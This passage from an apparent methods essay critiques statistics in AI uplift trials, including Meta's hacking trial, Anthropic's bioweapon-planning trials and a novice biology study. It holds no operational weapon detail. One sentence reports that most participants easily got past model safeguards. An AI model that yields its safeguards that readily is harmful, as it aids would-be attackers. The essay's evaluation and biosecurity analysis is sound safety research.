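The average for the whole sample doesn't move, because gains at the bottom cancel losses at the top. The problem appears when researchers study one end of the range or compare the two ends. In an example from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a company that gives AI to its weakest employees will see them improve. Similarly, if an experiment recruits people because they hold strong beliefs, those beliefs will tend to soften.

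A randomly chosen control group solves the problem. If half the bottom third work without AI both times, they also gain about 6.5 points on average, and only a gain beyond that counts as uplift. Meta's first hour was an earlier measurement of the same people. According to the guidelines, researchers use the word "baseline" for both this kind of measurement and a control group, but the measurement cannot replace the control group.

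### Does it explain Meta's result?

The novices in Meta's trial improved and the experts got slightly worse. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern if participants had been grouped by their scores in the first hour, but Wan and colleagues grouped them by reported past experience, which luck in the first hour could not affect.

Suppose the researchers in the invented example had sorted people with a questionnaire about experience that had a correlation of 0.7 with skill. The third with the least experience would average about 41 on both tests, because good and bad luck would be equally common among them each time. The questionnaire would misclassify some people, which would make the groups less different in skill, but it would not make either group's average move towards the overall average on the second test.

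Regression to the mean could still have affected Meta's result through dropout. Eighty-five people booked a session, and 62 completed both hours. Wan and colleagues do not report how many of the other 23 never turned up and how many left partway through. If people who did badly in the first hour were more likely to leave, those who stayed had been slightly lucky on average, and their scores would tend to fall in the second hour. That would hide some uplift among both novices and experts, so it would not explain why the novices improved.

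Regression to the mean would return in full if someone re-sorted Meta's participants by how many phases they completed in the first hour, to see who benefited most from the model. A floor effect would make the problem worse, because a person who completed no phases in the first hour could only stay level or improve.

Practice is a better explanation for the difference between the groups. Novices had more to learn from an hour of hacking than the experts, who did it for a living. If practice helped the novices and tiredness slightly hurt everyone, the result would look like Meta's even if the model were useless. Chance could also explain the difference. Working back from the two published p-values, as before, gives a p-value of about 0.36 for the difference between the novices' change and the experts' change. Meta's data therefore give little reason to believe that the model affected the two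 groups differently.

The model may also have really helped the novices, perhaps by more than 22%. Meta set no equivalence margin, and Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their trial could detect only large effects. The clearest finding, which requires no comparison between the hours, is that none of the 31 novices gained full control of an easy practice machine in an hour with Llama 3 405B. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar novices still runs from 0 to about 11%.

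## Anthropic's biology planning trials: how a bounded score limits measurable uplift

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic ran a series of trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, or protocols for making a virus, with or without its Claude models. As in the OpenAI and RAND trials, experts graded written work and participants did no laboratory work. Unlike in those trials, the gaps between the arms were large. People with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

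Anthropic used that ratio to help decide which safeguards the model needed. But the ratio has an upper limit because the scoring scale ends at full marks. In the Opus 4 trial the limit was 4, so the ratio could not reach one of Anthropic's thresholds, which was 5.

### From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 hired participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, one also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and one had the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans using a rubric that awarded points for each key step.

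Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan unworkable. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for extra protection, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached that threshold. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures.

Most of the later trials were about the next safety level, which covers substantial help to state weapons programmes. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. The table gives scores as a share of the points available.

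| Model and task | People with AI / without | Days | Score with AI | Score without | Ratio | Critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, weapon plan | 8–10 each | 2 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 1.70 | At least 1 each |
| Opus 4, weapon plan | 8–10 each | 2 | 0.63 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 2.53 | At least 1 each |
| Opus 4, virus protocol | Not stated | 2 | 0.50 | About 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
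| Opus 4.5, virus protocol | 10 / 11 | 4 | 0.67 | About 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6, virus protocol | 10 / 6 | 3 | 0.52 | Not stated | Not stated | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview, virus protocol | 12 / 6 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.37 or 0.27 | 1.7 or 2.4 | 4.3 |

The control scores marked "about" come from dividing the AI arm's score by the published ratio.

Anthropic registered two warning signs for Opus 4.5 in advance: a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI arm. The ratio was 1.97 and the average was 5.8, so the model avoided both. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

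The AI arm would have reached a ratio of 2 if it had scored one percentage point higher. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. A model with a true ratio of exactly 2 would get a measured ratio below 2 in about half of all trials, so a result of 1.97 is very weak evidence of whether Opus 4.5's true ratio was above or below 2.

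In the Mythos Preview model card, Anthropic reported that participants using the model produced significantly better protocols than the internet-only arm, but it gave the mean scores only in a chart. One reading of the chart is 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control arm. The two control figures may belong to different groups, because Anthropic also included the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, for comparison. The ratio of the model score to the control score is above 2 if the control score is 0.27, but below 2 if it is 0.37. The examples that follow use 0.37.

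Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not substitute for a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons. It based this mainly on sessions in which experts probed the model and on a separate exercise in which ten biologists used it to plan a catastrophic scenario. It also tested how well the model could design biological sequences, as supplementary evidence. By then Anthropic treated the virus trial as evidence about known weapons, and it applied safeguards to prevent the model from helping with those.

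### The limit on a ratio

If the control arm averages *p* on a scale that ends at 1, the AI arm can average at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*p* and the difference cannot exceed 1 − *p*.

| Control score | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible difference | AI score needed for a ratio of 2 | AI score needed for a ratio of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
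| 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0.74 | Impossible |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Impossible |

This limit applies even when there is no ordinary ceiling effect. Nobody in the virus trials produced a complete protocol, and the average scores were well below the maximum. But the control arm had scored a third of the points, so the ratio could not exceed three.

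Anthropic wrote that for Opus 4, an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group scored 0.25 out of a maximum of 1, so the highest possible ratio was 4 and the highest possible difference was 0.75. Even if every participant with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the result would have missed both upper thresholds. Reaching either threshold required a control score of 0.20 or lower.

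Anthropic took the threshold numbers from its analysis of real-world risk, where a novice's chance of success is presumably tiny and a fivefold increase is easy to imagine. It knew that a written test was a much weaker proxy, and adopted a similar threshold to be conservative. But applying the upper threshold to a bounded score made it less conservative, because the bound limits how large an increase the trial can measure.

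This did no harm, because Anthropic acted on the lower threshold. It was more cautious than its own rule required, since Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8. Assuming nine people in each arm, the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 if the figures after the "±" signs are standard deviations, and from about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% margins of error. (The upper end can exceed 4 because the control score is itself uncertain.) Both intervals include 2.8, so the uncertainty supports Anthropic's caution.

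The result for Sonnet 4 is less clear. On the first reading, its interval is about 1.1 to 2.5, which supports Anthropic's decision to treat the model as below the threshold. On the second reading, the interval is about 0.9 to 3.0, which does not support that decision.

Reusing these thresholds in a later trial would be worse, because with a control score of 0.37 no model could exceed 2.7-fold uplift, and every model would be rated acceptable.

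### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

The Mythos Preview scores look quite different depending on the measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.64 − 0.37 | 0.27 | About 26 more points on a 96-point rubric |
| Ratio | 0.64 ÷ 0.37 | 1.7 | People did 70% better, which is less than double |
| Odds ratio | (0.64 ÷ 0.36) ÷ (0.37 ÷ 0.63) | 3.0 | The model tripled something |

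The odds are the points earned divided by the points missed, which came to 1.78 for people with the model and 0.59 for people without it. The odds ratio is the product of two simpler ratios. The AI arm earned 1.73 times as many points as the control arm, and the control arm missed 1.75 times as many as the AI arm. The ordinary ratio uses only the first of these, so it doesn't reflect how much of the control arm's gap to a full score the model closed, which here was 43%.

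An odds ratio has no upper limit, because the odds grow without bound as a score approaches full marks. Suppose a model always triples the odds of earning a point. It would raise a control score of 0.10 to 0.25 (a ratio of scores of 2.5), 0.37 to 0.64 (1.7), and 0.80 to 0.92 (1.15). By the odds ratio, which is one reasonable measure, the model helps equally in all three cases, but the ratio of scores falls as the control score rises.

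The drawback is that people misread odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3 does not mean that people scored three times as high, though journalists would probably report it that way. Odds ratios are also meant for events that either happen or don't, so one calculated from average scores describes the odds of earning a rubric point, not the odds that a person succeeds. It also doesn't show whether the scale measures the right thing, since tripling the odds of earning a point for a trivial detail is no cause for alarm.

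The difference between the two arms' scores is the easiest of the three measures to interpret when points on the scale have a clear meaning, and the control arm's score does not directly inflate or shrink it. It also has a limitation, because the same 27-point gain could take someone from hopeless to mediocre or from competent to nearly flawless. Publishing both arms' scores lets readers calculate all three measures.

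### High scores for plans that would fail

The rubric adds up points, so a plan can earn most of them and still be useless. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged two-thirds of the points and nearly six critical failures. Anthropic noted that even one such failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

A modest rise in an average score can hide a much larger change in the chance that a protocol has no failures. Suppose that all 18 checks are equally hard and that failing one doesn't affect the others. With an average of 6.6 failures, the figure for Opus 4.6, about 1 protocol in 3,700 would be flawless. With 4.3, the figure for Mythos Preview, about 1 in 140 would be. The average score rose by less than a quarter between the two models, while the chance of a flawless protocol would rise about 27-fold. Real failures cluster, because a strong biologist passes more checks than a weak one,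 so flawless protocols are probably less rare than this calculation suggests, but the general point still holds.

In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered its warning threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures per protocol to 1.8 after consulting experts, and no longer listed a ratio. Under the simple assumptions above, about 0.6% of protocols would have no critical failures on paper at the old threshold, and about 15% would at the new one. The old threshold was indeed far from a working protocol, but the new one is late for an early warning.

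Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have crossed the old threshold. Opus 4.6 crossed neither the old threshold nor the new one, and Anthropic published the change before the Mythos Preview results, so there is little sign that it changed the threshold to clear a particular model. But changing a threshold between trials makes it less protective than a fixed one, even when the reasons are good.

The revised rule also leaves out the control arm. It counts the critical failures people make with the model, without comparing that count to the failures people make without it. A group of exceptional virologists could trigger the rule even if the model gave them no help. There is a case for such a rule, because a working weapon plan is dangerous whether or not the model contributed to it, but it measures what a person and a model can do together rather than uplift.

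Averages also don't show how good the best plan was, which matters because an attacker needs only one good plan. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, but the best protocol in each group had two.

Rubrics that reward detail can also give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better. In an automated test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a virology task where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, and did not believe the newer model was less capable. In a human trial, this bias would usually favour the AI arm, as OpenAI warned in 2024.

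### Strict and lenient graders

Random disagreement among graders makes scores noisier, so a real uplift is harder to detect, but it does not bias the average difference. When 30% of the variation in scores comes from such disagreement, a trial needs about 43% more people for the same statistical power. Having several graders mark each plan reduces this noise, and Anthropic did so in the scenario exercise with Mythos Preview. Its accounts of the virus trials do not report how closely graders agreed.

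A grader who is uniformly strict or lenient changes the ratio between the two groups' scores but not the difference. The earlier scores of 0.64 and 0.37 have a ratio of 1.7. A stricter grader who gave everyone 0.10 less would produce 0.54 and 0.27, raising the ratio to 2.0. A more lenient grader who gave everyone 0.10 more would lower it to 1.6. The difference would be 0.27 in all three cases.

If 10% of a rubric's points go to facts that anyone can find in a minute, both arms earn them and the ratio of their scores shrinks, as it would with a lenient grader. The ratio makes sense only if a score of zero means no progress, which depends on what earns points.

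In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that the model's users averaged a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures. In the next card, it reported 0.61 and 5.6 for what appears to be the same trial, without explaining the change. The score fell by nearly six percentage points, far more than the one point by which Opus 4.5 had fallen short of twice the control score. If the control score did not change, the ratio between the two falls from 1.97 to 1.8.

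Deloitte also updated its rubric for the weapon plans, and under the new rubric the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53. Regrading old plans under a new rubric is the right way to keep a comparison fair. It works best when graders see old and new plans shuffled together, with nothing to show which arm or year each came from, although they may still recognise a chatbot's prose.

### Why the ratios do not form a trend

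The headline ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4, 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and perhaps 1.7 for Mythos Preview don't show that newer models help less. Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.53 for weapon plans and 1.82 for virus protocols, so changing the task and the participants made a larger difference for one model than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

Trial length also affects measured uplift. The Opus 4 virus trial lasted two days and the Opus 4.5 trial four. The extra time helped the control arm, whose score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. Anthropic sensibly compared each AI arm with its own controls, but this did not make the ratios comparable between trials. The ratio of the AI arm's score to the control arm's rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference grew by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.33. The odds ratio also grew by about half, from 2.6 to 3.9. The two models therefore look similar by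 the ratio, but Opus 4.5 looks much more helpful by the difference. Neither measure shows how much of the change was due to the model and how much to the extra two days.

Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model yet, but its users scored 0.52, compared with the revised 0.61 for users of Opus 4.5, and made one more critical failure on average. The Opus 4.6 users had three days instead of four, which could explain the gap, but so could chance. With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.13, a gap of at least 0.09 would appear about 14% of the time between two equally helpful models.

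Random assignment protects comparisons only within a trial, and the Mythos Preview comparison may span two. The Opus 4.6 arm in that card has the same average number of critical failures that Anthropic had already published, so the Mythos Preview arm was probably added later. If the six control participants also came from the earlier round, they and the twelve Mythos Preview users were not randomly assigned to their groups from a single pool.

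To measure progress from one model to the next, researchers need to randomly assign people to the old model, the new model or no model in the same trial. Anthropic came close to this in a separate trial on creative biology. Participants using Opus 4.5 and those using Opus 4.6 both scored about twice as high as the control arm, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

### From control groups to expert ratings

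Anthropic's later cards rely less on controlled comparisons. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described five teams of three planning a catastrophic scenario with the model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also reported a significant uplift in a chemistry trial where seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. With groups of seven and three, a standard rank-based test can reach statistical significance only if the control participant does better in at most one of the 21 possible pairings, so a trial this small can detect little except an overwhelming advantage.

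The exercise that worried Anthropic most in that card paired six biologists with experts in using AI and asked each pair to design ways of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If every pair were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in five. Every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, against 16 hours with it, but their estimate is weaker evidence than a measurement from a control group.

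The published human results for Mythos 5.1 are mostly ratings. Experts who had worked with the model rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Anthropic reported a median of 2 among the biologists. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With only three ratings so far apart, one more could change the result considerably.

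*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the chemical and biological findings, agreed that the model probably did not reach Anthropic's threshold, but objected that the decision rested on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, which no outside body checked. Expert ratings avoid the limit that a bounded score places on the uplift ratio, but they have a problem also seen in Meta's hacking trial, where people's impressions of how much the model had helped barely matched their results.

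### When to keep the ratio

A good argument for using ratios in risk assessment is that an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its overall chance is the product of the chances for each stage. Suppose planning succeeds 20% of the time and the later stages together succeed 1% of the time, for an overall chance of 0.2%. If a model raises the success rate for planning to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.5%. The increase is 30 percentage points for planning and 0.3 for the whole attack, but the ratio is 2.5 for both. Even when nobody knows the baseline, a ratio also shows by what factor expected harm would grow, provided the number of attempts stays the same.

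This argument applies to probabilities of success, not to average rubric scores. A plan that earns 64% of the points is not 1.7 times as likely to work as one that earns 37%, and may be no more likely to work. The ratio is worth reporting alongside the success rates for outcomes that people either achieve or don't.

Harder tasks would lower the control score and raise the highest ratio the trial could measure. If the control arm scored 0.10 instead of 0.37, that limit would rise from 2.7 to 10. However, a task that almost nobody can do creates a floor effect. Anthropic moved towards harder tasks in its creative biology trial, which gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to design new laboratory workflows. It preregistered that a warning would require both a significant difference between the arms and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The AI arm scored about twice as much,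 but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Requiring both conditions prevents a warning when AI greatly improves plans that remain useless, but it could also miss a model that brings many people close to success.

Counting critical failures is better suited to plans that one mistake would ruin. Padding a plan with extra detail does not reduce the count, and a count of zero means that graders found no critical failures. Graders still have to agree on what is critical, and a fixed list of 18 failures may leave out a fatal one. Researchers should report the count for both arms, since they need the control arm's count to calculate uplift.

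Scoring each plan as pass or fail, for example by requiring no critical failures, comes closest to measuring whether the plan could work. But it needs more participants, because it discards the difference between a plan that nearly passes and one that fails badly. Even with the pass mark in the middle of the range, where it loses the least information, a trial needs over 50% more participants to match the power of the full scores. None of the 12 people who used Mythos Preview would have passed, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 0 to about 26%.

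## Novices and experts on biology questions: stratifying by baseline skill

Most of Anthropic's virus trials studied biologists with PhD-level training. In February 2026, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial of people who knew little biology. Novices with AI models answered hard biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet, and they outscored trained biologists on some sets of questions. The biologists worked without AI, so the trial measured uplift only for novices.

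### Ten generalists and 47 programmers

The 57 participants formed two cohorts. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months for $28 an hour. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on long coding and design tasks for $50 an hour, usually one task each.

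Zhang and colleagues classed all participants as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds, without testing them. One person in the internet-only condition later mentioned drawing on "past wet lab work", so the label may not have fitted everyone. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts.

The eight task sets included both public and private benchmarks. The table shows average scores as percentages, with a dash where Zhang and colleagues reported no score or showed it only in a chart.

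| Task set | Time limit | Tasks | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 1 | 58 | 53 | – | – |
| World Class Biology | 6 hours | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| ABC-Bench (coding) | 5 hours | 3 | 17 on one task | 78 on the same task | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | 18 | – | 28 | – | 11 average, 21 best |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 60 | 5 | 28 | 22 | – |
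| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 40 | 10 | 41 | 31 | 41 average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 40 | – | 25 | 33 | 49 best |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | 28 | – | 42 | – | 61 best |

Participants with AI access could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use Claude Opus 4 once Anthropic released it, halfway through the study. Each hour, they could request one report from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. All of these models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

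People without AI could search the web, but only through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study platform logged every question put to its own models but could not detect a chatbot open in another window. Zhang and colleagues argued that staff had little reason to cheat because they were paid by the hour, with no bonus for accuracy. A few participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped data collection early on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam.

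The programmers in this trial were randomised, but the ten generalists alternated, doing one task with AI and the next without it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and Active Site's laboratory trial, calls both trials randomised, which is wrong for the generalists. Alternation makes each person their own comparison and spreads practice across both conditions, which Meta's hacking trial did not do. But the generalists could tell which condition came next, and carryover from one question to the next could make the uplift look smaller, as in a crossover trial.

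### What the novices gained

Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) for the accuracy of novices with AI compared with novices without it. In their abstract, they wrote that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, a common misreading of odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI between 12% and 27%.

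Even the low end of that range is a large gain, but the interval warrants some caution because ten people answered all 206 written and multiple-choice questions. Giving each person more questions measures that person's uplift more precisely, but does little to show how much uplift varies between people. If it varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over ten people would have a standard error of about 3 points however many questions they answered. That is small enough to distinguish a gain of 12 points from zero, but perhaps not a gain of 4.

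Long-Form Virology, the longest task, was the only one of the eight sets without a clear gain. A plausible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues gave every participant a key scientific paper, so the people without AI did not have to find it. But only about 15 people attempted the task. If their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −27 to +17 points. The participants also differed from those who answered the written questions, so comparing the two kinds of task mixes the effect of the task with that of the participants' backgrounds.

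Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure is the share of cases in which a language model found no mention of such difficulty in the participants' notes. People don't write down every obstacle, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

### Novices with AI, experts without it, and models alone

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI or colleagues, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the tests of virology, pathogens and molecular biology. Some of the novices' lead may therefore come from having more time.

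Chance could account for some of it too. If two people with AI answered each question, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' accuracy would run from about 20% to 36% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from about 31% to 52% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts' scores of 22% and 31% are near the bottom of those ranges and also have a margin of error. The trial shows that AI brought novices close to expert scores on these questions, but it does not firmly establish that they overtook the experts.

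The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone got 49%, almost double the 25% that novices got with AI. A novice who submitted that model's answers unchanged would have beaten most of the participants. But novices could not have known which model to trust, because the researchers identified the best one only after grading. The average model is a fairer comparison, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test it scored the same as novices with AI.

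On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices outscored the best model, 28% to 21%. The confidence interval for the novices runs from about 10% to 53%, because there were only 18 questions with one answer to each. This was also the benchmark whose questions some participants had found online.

Participants got less out of the models than the models could give, seemingly because they were unsure which answers to trust. More than 80% tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Nobody assigned participants to defer, so those who did may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that deferring would help, because someone who scores 5% without help will often replace a model's right answer with a wrong one.

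This makes the measured uplift a poor estimate of the most a novice could achieve with the same models. Practice with them, or more trust in them, might have raised the scores considerably. In hacking, where agents can carry out a whole task alone, the human may add even less.

Novices also had trouble judging when they were right. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average, against 35% for equally confident people without it. Training may matter most for this kind of judgment, because a biologist can spot an answer that makes no sense. In the laboratory trial, the models gave novices no clear advantage. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) found that the models had often given them incorrect advice.

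### Why one average is not enough

Suppose a model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points and does nothing for experts. A trial with equal numbers of each would find an average uplift of 10 points, and a trial with nine novices for every expert would find 18. Both averages would be correct for their trials, but neither would match the uplift for novices or for experts.

A sample of only novices avoids that problem but leaves the uplift for trained people unknown. Their uplift could be smaller, because they already know much of the information a model can provide, or larger, because they ask better questions and notice errors. OpenAI's 2024 trial found a larger gain among experts, but the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse.

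Whether novices or experts gain more from AI can depend on the measure. If AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 for everyone, novices who start at 5% would reach 18%, a gain of 13 percentage points, and experts who start at 22% would reach 54%, a gain of 32 points. Experts would gain more in percentage points, but novices would gain more in relative terms, because their accuracy would rise by a factor of 3.6, compared with 2.5 for experts. The odds ratio would be the same for both groups. Researchers therefore have to choose the measure before they ask which group benefits most.

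### Which group is more dangerous to help?

Some people worry more about experts because a biological attack has many steps, and trained people can already do most of them. Help from a model with one step may be enough for an expert but useless to a novice who still can't do the others. Some historical evidence supports this view. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

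Experts would probably also benefit earlier. If people with some training can use a new model to do harm before novices can, a policy triggered only by uplift among novices will take effect too late. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can also "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test far more designs. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that attention to lone attackers leaves terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined".

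Novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would have about 300 would-be attackers without a PhD and, on average, 0.2 with one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers less protection than many people assume.

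In *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, the most likely attacker is a powerful one, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But weak attackers can quickly become the more likely threat as the number of steps required falls. In a simplified version, suppose there are 1,500 novices for every expert, and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each step while an expert has a 95% chance. Experts would account for about 68 times as many successful attacks as novices if an attack took ten steps, but novices would account for about 47 times as many as experts if it took three.

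AI could help novices without removing any steps. If it doubled their chance of success at each of the ten steps to 60%, they would complete all ten about a thousand times as often and would overtake the experts.

The two sides disagree mostly about how many hard steps remain, and a test of written answers cannot settle that. The argument from numbers also implies that finding no detectable uplift in a trial of novices would offer little reassurance. With 1,500 novices per expert, raising the novices' chance of success by 0.003 percentage points, which no feasible trial could detect, would add about as many attacks as raising the experts' chance by 4 points.

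### Balancing the arms and adjusting for skill

A trial that includes both novices and experts needs to keep differences in baseline skill from distorting the comparison between arms. Suppose 20 trained biologists and 20 novices take part, and 20 of the 40 are randomly assigned to the AI arm. About one time in nine, one arm will get at least 13 of the biologists. If biologists score 30 points higher than novices on average, a 13 to 7 split shifts the expected difference between the arms by 9 points, even if the AI has no effect.

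Stratified randomisation by baseline skill prevents this by putting ten biologists and ten novices in each arm. It works best with a few groups, called strata, that strongly predict the result. Splitting 40 people by degree, programming experience and past AI use would leave some strata with too few people to divide evenly between the arms.

Strata are coarse, since two people with the same degree can differ a lot. Researchers can also give everyone a baseline test and adjust for the score in the analysis, usually with a method called analysis of covariance. If *r* is the correlation between the baseline score and the final score, the baseline accounts for a share *r*² of the variation in final scores. Adjustment removes that share and leaves 1 − *r*². According to *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, the number of people needed shrinks by the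 same factor:

people needed with adjustment = people needed without it × (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation with final score | Variance left | People needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 182 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 150 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 102 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 38 |

*Power Analysis and Sample Size Planning in ANCOVA Designs* gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between the covariate and the outcome reduces the sample needed for a three-group experiment from 63 people to 48.

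Adjusting for the first score is also better than subtracting it from the second, because subtraction assumes that a person's whole early lead will persist. In a version of Meta's trial where half the participants worked twice without AI, subtraction would have required 248 people, while adjustment would have required about 200.

The baseline test has to suit the participants. Novices without AI scored about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so on a similar test beforehand nearly everyone would have scored near the bottom, and the results would have predicted almost nothing. A test of how well people find and understand technical information might have worked better. Adjusting for something that happens after the trial begins, such as how well participants understand the task after an hour with a chatbot, can remove part of the uplift.

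### Testing whether uplift differs between groups

To compare uplift in novices and experts, a trial should test whether the effects in the two groups differ significantly from each other. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, says that this is the question to ask, and statisticians call the test an interaction test. Testing each group separately does not show whether novices gained more. Even if uplift is significant among novices and not among experts, the experts' uplift may be just as large, with a slightly noisier result.

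Such tests need many people. Suppose a trial has 100 novices and 100 experts, with each group split equally between the arms, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group and arm.

1. The overall uplift compares 100 people with 100 people. Its standard error is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 2.8 points.
2. The uplift within each skill group compares 50 people with 50 people. Its standard error is 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 4 points.
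3. The difference between the two uplifts carries the error of both. Its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, twice that of the overall uplift.

Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference between novices and experts that is as large as the average uplift therefore takes four times the sample. Detecting a difference half as large, which is more realistic, takes 16 times the sample. The statistician Andrew Gelman put this rule in the title of a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

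In each row of the next table the average uplift is 8 points, which 200 people give about an 80% chance of detecting.

| True uplift, novices / experts | Difference | Power to detect the difference with 200 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 0 points | 16 | 81% | About 200 |
| 12 / 4 points | 8 | 29% | About 780 |
| 10 / 6 points | 4 | 11% | About 3,140 |

Only the first row, in which experts gain nothing at all, is within reach of a trial designed to measure the average.

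Testing novices and experts separately would be misleading in this trial. If both groups gained 8 points, each would have about a 52% chance of showing a significant result. In about half of such trials, exactly one group would reach significance, and a careless reader would conclude that AI helps novices but not experts, or the reverse.

Anyone who wanted to extend Zhang and colleagues' work to experts would face the same problem. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a first study has 100 people, and a second study that tests whether the effect is 70% smaller under another condition needs 800. Recruiting 400 biologists for the expert half of such an uplift trial would be very hard, so it is more practical to estimate the experts' uplift by itself, with an interval, than to try to prove that it differs from the novices'.

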